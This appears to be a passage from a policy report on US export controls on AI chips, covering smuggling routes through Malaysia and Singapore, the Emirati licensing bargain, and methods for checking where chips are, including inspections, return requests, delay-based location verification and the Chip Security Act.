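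Whether restricting a model keeps a dangerous capability from foreigners depends on the capability. When Anthropic investigated the report behind the June controls, it found that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. If that is right, foreigners denied access to Fable 5 could still get these capabilities by downloading K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but K2.7's weights are public, so others can repeat its test. The restrictions still limit foreigners' access to AI that can carry out harder cyberattacks. Tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

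Running an open-weight model also takes chips. Storing K3's 2.8 trillion weights at 8 bits each takes 2.8 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and answering questions takes more. A large Chinese company can easily get that many chips, and a smaller one can rent them from a Chinese cloud provider. Serving millions of users takes far more chips, so the chip controls still matter at that scale.

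Distillation can spread a restricted model's capabilities beyond the company that gained access to it. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers, people in any country can now use any capabilities K3 gained from them. Anthropic can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied, even if it closes 25,000 accounts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a distilled model can keep strong coding skills while retaining little of the original's safety training.

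## What intermediary states do and what they stand to lose

American export rules apply to anyone who handles an American chip in Johor or Singapore, but police and customs officers there enforce their own country's law. A shipment to China can therefore break American rules without breaking local law. Local officials may also know less about the shipment than the server manufacturer does. The Malaysian and Singaporean governments earn a great deal from ports and data centres, and want to keep both American suppliers and Chinese customers.

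### Malaysia's permit

Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to export high-performance US chips or move them through the country. The trade ministry, MITI, announced this in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), relying on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on Malaysia's control list. Under this clause, an exporter must give 30 days' notice if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone will use the goods for a "restricted activity".

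That phrase creates a problem because the act defines a restricted activity as supporting weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealing with people who do. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim, concludes that on a plain reading an exporter who suspects no such use doesn't have to give notice. Someone sending H200s to a Shanghai company that makes shopping software could therefore argue that the shipment needed no permit, despite the ministry's announcement. Customs officers have since treated shipments without permits as violations, but a defendant could still make that argument in court. The ministry could settle the question by adding the chips to the control list, which it said in 2025 it was considering.

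An applicant for a permit must also attach a re-export licence from the country the chips came from. For an American chip on its way to China, that means a licence from BIS. Malaysia can thus block shipments that lack BIS approval without writing American rules into its own law.

A company that knowingly breaks the notice requirement faces a fine of up to RM20 million (about $4.9 million). That is well under half the value of one shipment that customs officers stopped in October 2026, so a large smuggler could treat the fine as a business cost. Individuals risk more because they can go to prison for up to ten years.

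### Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Officers found the October shipment, 30 servers worth about $12.2 million, on the 15th in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. Fortune reports that the servers had come from one Asian country, declared as electric components, and were going to another without a permit. Customs has not named either country, so the case does not establish that the servers were going to China. Officials believe one syndicate was behind five smuggling attempts, including a shipment of 72 servers that they seized in June.

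The June servers were worth about $180,000 each and the October ones about $407,000, so the later shipment may have contained newer chips. Customs said the syndicate routed the servers through Malaysia to avoid restrictions on the next leg of the journey. A supplier will probably ask fewer questions about a delivery to Kuala Lumpur than one to Shenzhen, and goods in transit don't need a Malaysian buyer.

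In November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysia had received no evidence of data-centre tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The seizures don't contradict him, because the servers were passing through an airport and nobody has said they came from a data centre. But his statement is not very reassuring, because Malaysia has little information about who the tenants are.

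### What the Malaysian government knows

On 1 December Johari asked in parliament how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the new rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he has asked the United States for the importers' names, which would let Malaysia track shipments in a public registry.

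His complaint is only partly fair. Importers file customs declarations, which reporters used to trace Megaspeed's chips. The product codes on those declarations are too broad to identify AI servers, but Malaysia could fix that itself by requiring importers to report any server that contains an advanced chip, which its export directive already defines by performance.

An American list would still help, although the shortfall in Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips suggests the list might be incomplete. Comparing the two countries' records could reveal more than either country's records alone.

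Neither set would identify the tenants. In *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, Teoh (2026) reports that Malaysian data centres don't have to disclose their end users, and that people in the industry believe about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that half could power 500,000 H100s. The real number must be lower, because some of the capacity runs ordinary services such as social media and online shops.

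Malaysia's statements about Megaspeed changed quickly in November 2026. On the 10th Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had made a formal request. Three days later his ministry said that nobody had cleared the company. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that Malaysia was investigating it by the 18th, and that on the 19th a deputy minister promised a review of past shipments under domestic law. The government seems to have been responding more to events in Washington than to anything its own inspectors had found.

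It acted faster after BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. At the trade ministry's direction, data-centre operators were told not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide them with services. This goes further than the list, which may not stop a listed company from renting.

### What Malaysia could lose

Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion of data-centre investment in 2021 and RM95.8 billion (about $23 billion) in the first half of 2026, when data centres made up almost 44 per cent of all approved investment. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts the data-centre total for the first nine months of 2026 at RM123.5 billion. Across the whole economy, the United States was the largest foreign investor in those nine months, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each.

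Most of the data centres at risk do not exist yet. Malaysia's 117 approved projects could draw up to 23.5 gigawatts, about 17 times the capacity Teoh reports. Some of that was probably never going to be built. A former manager of one project told Mustaffa that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, with half of it meant for Chinese clients. He thinks up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one anonymous person's guess, but it suggests the announced totals overstate what Malaysia would lose.

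The Megaspeed scandal and the expectation of new controls were enough to stall financing before the American rule appeared. On 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia were on hold and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose data-centre business is an Nvidia partner, had lost an eighth of its market value that week as investors tried to guess how much it depended on Megaspeed. Since the rule came out, lenders have become choosier, and projects that rely on Chinese customers may struggle to raise money.

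New approvals may have slowed even earlier. Subtracting the half-year figure from the nine-month one leaves RM27.7 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of RM47.9 billion a quarter in the first half. A single large project can greatly change a quarter's total, and the two figures may define the sector slightly differently. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also describes an industry that already faced questions about financing and returns, so not every cancelled project can be blamed on the rule.

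The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim as saying that the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of workers in the semiconductor industry. That industry employs far more people than data centres do, but the restrictions mainly cover chips going into data centres, so it is unclear how many of those jobs they would affect. Malaysia still has a strong reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington, because the United States is one of its chip industry's main customers.

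### Singapore prosecutes the lie

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". But Singapore expects local companies to take such controls into account, and it prosecutes those that use fraud to get around them. In the Aperia case, for example, prosecutors have charged company officers with lying to suppliers about who would use the servers. The police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025, and the ministry says that no foreign government asked them to.

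This approach lets Singapore help enforce American controls without accepting that they bind it, but it works only if somebody was deceived. A company that openly tells its supplier it will rent the servers to ByteDance has committed no fraud. The law may also work poorly when the supplier's own people are involved. In the Super Micro case, a defendant could argue that the company was not deceived, because its co-founder allegedly helped arrange the false documents.

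Singapore's authorities also complained in November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in the 2025 investigation. That is compatible with the joint inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025, because officers can visit a site together without sharing the evidence that led them there. The two governments have since agreed to keep lines of communication open, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

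### The Emirati bargain

The United Arab Emirates has offered Washington assurances in return for chips. It had reason to do so before Malaysia did, because BIS has required a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE since 2023. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and promised to phase out Chinese hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and responsible use.

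G42's compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, is supposed to satisfy American officials that the chips stay in place and that only approved customers use them. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. That is about as much computing power as ByteDance planned to rent in Malaysia.

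The bargain suits a country like the UAE, where G42, a company with close ties to the government, buys a large share of the chips. If G42 broke its promises, Washington could stop the next shipment, which would also hurt the country's leaders. No company in Malaysia could make a similar promise for all 117 projects. G42's assurances also don't cover small resellers in Dubai's free zones, the kind of company that usually appears in smuggling cases.

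### Other places on the routes

BIS has treated **Hong Kong** as part of China for export licences since 2020, so it offers no licensing advantage. It is still useful to smugglers after a server has left its declared destination, because its government doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions. Some of the shipments that C4ADS traced through Southeast Asia and India ended in Hong Kong.

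**Taiwan** makes many of the servers and has its own export controls. It also relies on American support against China, which gives it a stronger reason than its neighbours to cooperate. The reported indictments of Nvidia employees there suggest it is willing to prosecute people inside the industry.

**Thailand** appears in the known cases mostly on paper, as the address of companies whose names the alleged smugglers used on orders.

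**India and Vietnam** appear mainly as transit points for the small shipments in C4ADS's trade records.

### What a government can change

Many of the features that attract honest businesses to a trading hub also attract smugglers. The table shows what a government could do about each feature and what it would stand to lose by acting.

| What attracts smugglers | What a government could do | Cost to honest trade |
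|---|---|---|
| Fast transit through free zones | Open a random sample of boxes declared as electronics | Delays for a few shipments |
| Easy incorporation | Verify the owners and premises of companies that import many advanced chips | Low, because few companies do |
| Local demand that explains large imports | Compare each operator's chips with its electricity supply | Some paperwork |
| Weak re-export law | Put advanced chips on the control list | Low for operators that keep their chips |
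| Good relations with both powers | Very little | Loss of Chinese or American investment |

The first four measures would mostly make diversion harder, and a government could take them without turning away Chinese tenants. Regulating rental is more difficult because the business depends on those tenants. Malaysia could require data centres to report their large customers, but if half of its capacity serves China, some of those customers would leave rather than appear on a list that American officials might see.

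Inspections also cost money, and much of the benefit would go to the United States. Anwar has said that foreign investors who want the government's help in protecting their supply chains should pay for it. Nvidia could easily afford to fund a team of customs inspectors at Kuala Lumpur airport, although the inspectors would have to answer to the Malaysian government, not the company.

### The charge of overreach

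Singapore objects that one country's police cannot enforce another country's export controls. Anwar's objection is more political. He told the South China Morning Post that Malaysia was not leaning towards either power, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026). He said that if Washington forbids an American company to ship chips to China, Malaysia will observe that condition but keep working with Chinese companies.

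The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he repeated this position in parliament and rejected any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. The November rule doesn't forbid such investment, so the two governments may be closer on factories than his speech suggests. They are further apart on data centres, where the rule directly affects which customers a Malaysian operator can serve.

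Malaysia has a stronger complaint about unequal treatment. Its operators now need licences that American companies in Johor don't, and BIS is more willing to approve H200s sold directly from the United States to China than H200s that go through Malaysia. A Malaysian official could reasonably conclude that Washington is more concerned about other countries selling the chips to China than about China having them.

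The American reply is that the five countries present a higher risk of diversion and that a supplier may set conditions on its own product. Through licensing, BIS learns who is buying and how many chips they will get, information it does not get when servers are smuggled. Johari accepted much of this when he called the chips strategic assets and said that data centres should comply. The reply is a weaker defence of the rule's threats against governments that tolerate evasion. Trade penalties against a whole country put pressure on its policy as well as on the buyers of American goods, which is much closer to making it take sides.

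### Whether the trade moves elsewhere

The clearest shift so far is that Chinese companies have turned from importing chips to renting them. There is much less evidence that smugglers have moved from one country to another. C4ADS found shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in the same few years, so dealers already had several routes to choose from. Malaysia's permit requirement did not stop smugglers from trying Kuala Lumpur airport, since both seizures came about a year or more after it took effect.

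Smuggling should move between countries more easily than the rental of computing power. A dealer needs a new shell company and a freight agent, which might take a few weeks to arrange, while a data centre needs land, a power connection and billions of dollars' worth of equipment. A Chinese tenant can look for another landlord, as Tencent did in Japan, but the November rule applies to large Chinese customers wherever the data centre is. A smuggler can still avoid the country licence by moving from Malaysia to India.

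Even so, a smuggler who moves to a new country has to find trustworthy partners and learn which officials inspect what, and will make mistakes. Grey-market prices for B300 servers in China were higher in early December 2026 than in October, but this is weak evidence that supply had become harder, because prices were already climbing steeply before the rule.

Trade statistics could provide a better test. Every month, researchers could measure the gap between China's recorded server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded server exports to China, and do the same for Thailand, Vietnam and India. If the Malaysian gap shrank after November 2026 and the Vietnamese gap grew by about as much, the trade would probably have moved to Vietnam. If the Vietnamese gap grew much less, the rule would probably have reduced the total trade.

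Governments in the region could also make it harder for smugglers to move between countries. Anwar has discussed the American restrictions with Singapore, hopes to raise them with Indonesia and wants Southeast Asian countries to adopt a common position. If they agreed on the same permit and register of importers, smugglers would gain little by crossing a border. So far, though, he has presented a common position as a way to strengthen their case in negotiations, and bargaining only for looser rules would not close the smuggling routes.

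## Checking buyers, sites and the location of chips

Anyone who restricts chips needs to check whether a buyer told the truth and whether the chips stayed where the buyer said they would. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks that they think the United States could introduce within about a year. Using their own judgement rather than test results, they rate each check by how hard it is to evade and how much access it needs to a company's buildings or private records.

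| Check | Who could do it | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer checks | Exporter or auditor | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those checks | Auditor, with BIS review | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business checks | Auditor | Low | Not invasive |
| Document tracing | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | BIS or auditor | High | Invasive |
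| Fixed cameras | BIS or auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up |
| Video walkthrough | BIS or auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | BIS or auditor | High | Relatively invasive |
| Audits of cloud supply | Cloud provider, then BIS or auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location verification | Chip designer, exporter and owner | High | Not invasive |

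### Checks on the buyer before the sale

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a seller finds out who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. Exporters already ask for basic information such as a company's address, date of incorporation and financial statements, and some compare the answers with the local business register. For risky orders, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters also collect the ultimate owners' names and shareholdings and the addresses where the chips will run. The exporter would then screen all these names against the Entity List and the US government's lists of sanctioned parties and military end users.

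Checking each customer this way takes a lot of work, so they suggest that exporters use automated services such as WireScreen. The cost is modest compared with a server order worth millions of dollars. But a service can only find links that appear in its data, and a shell company formed last month will not be on any list. A company can also change owners after it passes the check.

An auditor can verify that the exporter checked its customers. BIS could then compare the audited reports with shipping records and flag any large customer that has no report. This would catch an exporter that skipped a customer, but not two apparently unrelated companies that have the same hidden owner and each buy just less than the amount that triggers a report.

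A line-of-business check compares a customer's stated plans with its known business. It would have raised questions about the alleged front company in Tampa, but it does little against a buyer that calls itself a cloud company.

Checking the electricity supply is a better test for such a buyer. At about 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, 1,000 eight-chip servers need roughly 11 megawatts. A seller can ask to see the power contract and call the utility to confirm it. This is much harder to fake than a lease, which the Super Micro defendants allegedly forged, because the utility would have to confirm a supply that doesn't exist.

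*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Nvidia now wants to see a neocloud's customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. The company probably wants to stop scarce chips from sitting idle, but the policy would also make it harder for an operator to explain thousands of boxed servers in a warehouse. Nvidia has not published the requirements and declined to comment on them.

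### Following the paperwork

After a sale, an auditor can pick chips at random and trace each one through the documents from the factory to the data centre. The auditor first checks that the parties, quantities and destinations match across the licence, purchase order, invoice and end-user statement, then compares these documents with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the goods) and the receiving site's intake records. BIS already has the authority to do this, but Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does so. They think language models could do much of the reading, which would keep the cost down.

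People can forge any of these documents, so the check is stronger if the auditor gets each one from the firm that issued it. A smuggler who can fake an invoice still has no control over an airline's tracking records. The check works best on direct sales, because an auditor often has no right to see a foreign reseller's records. Avellar and Grunewald therefore expect the method mainly to show whether American companies and their subsidiaries are selling directly to forbidden customers, though few of the known smugglers bought that way.

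### Inspecting the data centre

An on-site inspection is the most direct check. Before the visit, the operator sends its inventory, a map of its racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors look for particular serial numbers, photograph what they find and report any gaps to BIS.

To do this they need to know which chips should be there, and they can't learn this from BIS's export records. BIS already requires the data-centre owners it has vetted in advance to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. It could require the same of every large foreign buyer as a licence condition.

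A sticker with a serial number proves very little, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case showed. Each advanced chip contains its own secret cryptographic key, so inspectors can have the chips switched on and verify each one's identity. Inspectors should also check who is showing them round. Prosecutors say one of the Super Micro defendants posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection.

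Inspections require the host government's permission and are expensive because trained people have to travel. They can also fail if the operator knows about them in advance. An operator with two sites could show inspectors the same chips at both, a week apart, unless the inspectors record the chips' identities or visit both sites on the same day.

Inspecting a site by video is cheaper than visiting it. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee who walks through the building with a camera. The feed could be faked, since AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that sign their footage with a key stored in the hardware, and placing each camera in view of at least one other. During a walkthrough, the auditor can make unscripted requests, such as asking the employee to open a particular server or hold up a code.

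These precautions show that the video is live, but not that the servers are real, since dummies would look the same on camera. The auditor should therefore have the chips authenticate themselves during the call. One advantage of fixed cameras over any visit is that they can record someone removing servers after the inspectors leave.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If a share f of the chips is missing, the chance that one chosen at random is present is 1 − f, and the chance that n of them are all present is about (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

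1 − (1 − f)^n.

With 5 per cent of the chips missing, 60 checks give

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95,

or a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so 60 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 5,000. Small losses are harder to find. If only 1 per cent of the chips are missing, 60 checks find a gap less than half the time, and inspectors need about 300 to reach 95 per cent.

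A few random checks can reveal a large loss if inspectors choose the chips from import or sales records. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's hardware fell 50,000 chips short of the 136,000 imported. If all 50,000 had gone, seven random checks from those records would have had a 96 per cent chance of revealing the loss. An inspector working from a list that omits the missing chips, such as the operator's own, could check every chip on it and find nothing wrong.

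Inspectors also have to pick each chip at random. Smugglers move whole servers and racks, so checking 60 chips in one rack amounts to little more than a single check. The formula also holds only if checks never fail. If the operator can fool inspectors about half of the missing chips, the chance of finding that chips are missing with 60 checks drops from 95 to 78 per cent, and getting back to 95 per cent takes nearly twice as many checks.

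One missing chip gives inspectors a reason to ask where it went and to check many others. It does not prove smuggling, because chips break and are sent away for repair.

### Asking for a chip back

Random return requests would let BIS check chips without sending inspectors to them. BIS would name a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or commercial office, where staff would confirm its identity and return it. BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip, and the embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a counterfeit chip or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

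They argue that the burden on owners would be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. At that rate, an operator with 136,000 chips would replace about 610 a year, and 60 return requests would add about a tenth to the work. An operator with 2,000 chips would replace only about nine a year, so 60 requests would be a serious nuisance. BIS could lend replacements while the chips were away, or check small operators another way. In Nvidia's newest racks, several chips share a circuit board, so an owner might have to send the whole board.

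The deadline leaves enough time to bring a chip back from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur. The flight takes about four hours, and a courier could carry the chip in hand luggage and arrive with a day to spare. Requiring owners to use a company such as DHL, which records where it collects a parcel, would help a little.

A smuggler's bigger problem is that somebody else now owns the chip. A dealer who sold 500 servers to a dozen buyers in China would have to find the server containing the requested chip and persuade its owner to take it apart. Return requests should therefore work well against resellers, but less well against a company that has moved chips to its own data centre in China.

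### Auditing what a cloud provider rents out

All of these checks can succeed while a Chinese company uses every chip in the building over the internet. To find that out, an auditor has to look at what the operator supplies to each customer. For each one, the provider would calculate

operations = peak speed of a chip × share of peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips.

A customer that uses 1,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed performs about 3 × 10^24 operations. Under the proposal, providers would report such totals twice a year, with supporting billing records. Because the November 2026 rule limits speed rather than total operations, an auditor enforcing it would mainly need records of how many chips each customer had at any given time.

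Providers already have usage data because they bill by the hour. Ansari classes the use of these records as ready to deploy. Under one proposal Ansari describes, providers would count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Software can also infer the type of work chips are doing from signals such as power use and network traffic. In cooperative settings, it has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

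A dishonest provider could attribute a Chinese tenant's chips to a local company. An auditor can make this harder by adding up the chips attributed to all customers and comparing the total with the number of chips the provider has and with its electricity bill. If the provider has 10,000 chips and its customers account for 7,000, the provider should explain the other 3,000.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud, to catch those who split their work among several providers. Honest customers may dislike this more than any other check described here, because their competitors would value a list of who is renting how much computing power.

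### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Delay-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works in four steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.
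4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is no more than

2.5 × 200 = 500 kilometres

from the server. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 3 of the 5 milliseconds, the chip would be within 200 kilometres, but the 500-kilometre limit would still be true.

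A smuggler can easily delay a reply, but this only raises the chip's maximum possible distance from the server, so it can't make a chip in China look as if it is in Malaysia. A busy network can also delay replies from an honest owner's chip, so the server should send several challenges and use the fastest reply.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre and high-speed links could shorten the delay enough to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This would fool a verifier that estimates distance from typical internet delays. A verifier can prevent this by basing its calculation on the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no link can exceed. The 5-millisecond reply then puts the chip within 750 kilometres.

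That is still precise enough for many purposes. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, whatever the connection. Confirming that a chip is in Hanoi is harder, because the city is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. The landmark would have to be close to the data centre, and the reply would have to arrive within about a millisecond.

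The location check works only if the chip's key stays secret. A smuggler could place an ordinary computer next to the landmark server to relay messages, but each message would still have to travel to China and back for the chip's signature. If the smuggler extracted the key, that computer could sign messages itself, and the chip would appear to be there. A smuggler who controlled a landmark could also falsify the times, so using several landmarks with different owners would be safer.

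A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected, so the system can't locate one in a warehouse, a lorry or an aircraft. A smuggler in China can also leave a chip offline. The system can't distinguish an offline smuggled chip from one waiting for its data centre to open, and Megaspeed's missing chips would not have replied in either case. The system can still list the chips that have never replied or have stopped replying, with the last known owner of each. Inspectors could then spend their time on those.

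The system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For $12.5 million, one could buy about 23 B300 servers at the factory price. They report that engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 to help customers monitor the health of their chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at their authorised locations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia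 said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence.

Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. It also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to tell Johor from Singapore, and it can't identify a building.

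The requirement should work on companies that want more chips. An American reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly promise to install the software if that helped its customers get approval. The requirement will work less well on a shell company that buys once through a distributor and never deals with Nvidia again. The arrangement also leaves Nvidia checking its own customers, as it did with Megaspeed. BIS could reduce that conflict of interest by receiving the raw results directly, including the list of chips that did not respond.

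### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

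The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes his approval as the last one the measures needed to be added to the defence bill. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed that bill.

The wording that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House in June gives the best idea of what the law might require, though the final text may differ. Within a year of enactment, the commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that go abroad or change hands there. The secretary could choose among four kinds of mechanism, and vary the choice by region and by company:

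- regular on-site audits or inventories;
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the secretary trusts, that it still controls all its chips;
- replies to a landmark server;
- anything else that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The act therefore might not put a tracker in every chip. Microsoft might only have to sign a statement about its data centre in Johor, while a local operator nearby would have to answer location pings. That would repeat the unequal treatment Malaysia already complains about, but it would let BIS concentrate on the operators it knows least.

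The June wording allows, but does not require, the secretary to keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it, and to make companies supply the information. Without a register, BIS could hardly run random return requests, and inspectors would have no independent list to sample from, so the register may matter more than the choice of mechanism.

### Objections and replies

**Location checks may not work.** The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did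 not respond to questions about it. But it has since announced that it will impose location checks on foreign customers itself, which makes it hard to argue that they are infeasible. It is still unclear whether the checks can withstand a determined smuggler, since a working prototype does not test that.

**It may expose private information.** A reply to a landmark contains a signature but no customer data. The register is more sensitive because it would give an American agency a list of who uses advanced chips in other countries. Some of those countries restrict sending data abroad, and the June wording requires the secretary to work out how the rules would apply there. BIS would get most of what it needs to find diverted chips by recording the owner and the site, and asking for tenants' names only when something looks wrong.

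**It may weaken security.** Any new way of communicating with a chip could give hackers a way in, and foreign buyers may fear that Washington will use it to shut their chips down. The June wording partly addresses these concerns, because it does not direct the secretary to require a kill switch, a hardware change or anything that would meaningfully undermine the chip's security. Some buyers will still worry, because a chip designer that can update firmware to add location checks could later update it to do something else. Buyers already run that risk with any chip whose firmware they can't inspect. Publishing the location-check code would at least let them see what that part does.

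**Tracking may reduce sales.** The chip makers' association fears that buyers will turn to untracked foreign chips. The June wording lets the secretary waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much, subject to other conditions. Supporters reply that tracking could increase sales. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) predicts in its findings that better detection would allow looser controls and larger shipments to more partners. *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report, describes a letter in which three companies predict faster export approvals and bigger contracts. All three develop location technology and acknowledge that they would benefit.

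The November rule has strengthened the supporters' case. A Malaysian operator with honest customers now has to wait for a licence, and it would probably accept tracking if that shortened the wait. But BIS would have to shorten the wait in return, and under the June wording the secretary would only recommend any such relaxation to Congress.

**The Chip Security Act may be too weak.** Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections where it should call for random ones. This criticism is fair, because an operator that knows the inspection date can borrow or fake what it needs. She also objects that the original bill gave the government 180 days to require the first mechanisms, while the later version gives it a year. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, chips may not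 need a mechanism until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms could take until about 2030. The March text also required companies to report chips they could not account for, but the June text made this optional, as something the secretary "may" include. A system that detects when chips stop responding would be of little use to BIS if no one had to report them.

### Who enforces the checks

BIS can't do much of this checking itself. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave it short of resources. Company-1 is said to have bought Super Micro servers worth more than five times that amount. BIS staff are especially scarce where the checks are needed. A single officer once covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. At one site every working day, that officer would have needed more than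 five months to visit Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects, with no time for sites anywhere else.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore want BIS to accredit private auditors, which it does not yet do. Auditors can hire faster than a government agency and may already have staff in Kuala Lumpur. But auditors want to be hired again, which is a problem if the operator chooses and pays them, as Megaspeed did for its census. BIS could assign the auditors itself and charge operators a standard fee. It could also send its own inspectors to repeat a small random sample of the audits, and withdraw accreditation from any firm that missed something obvious.

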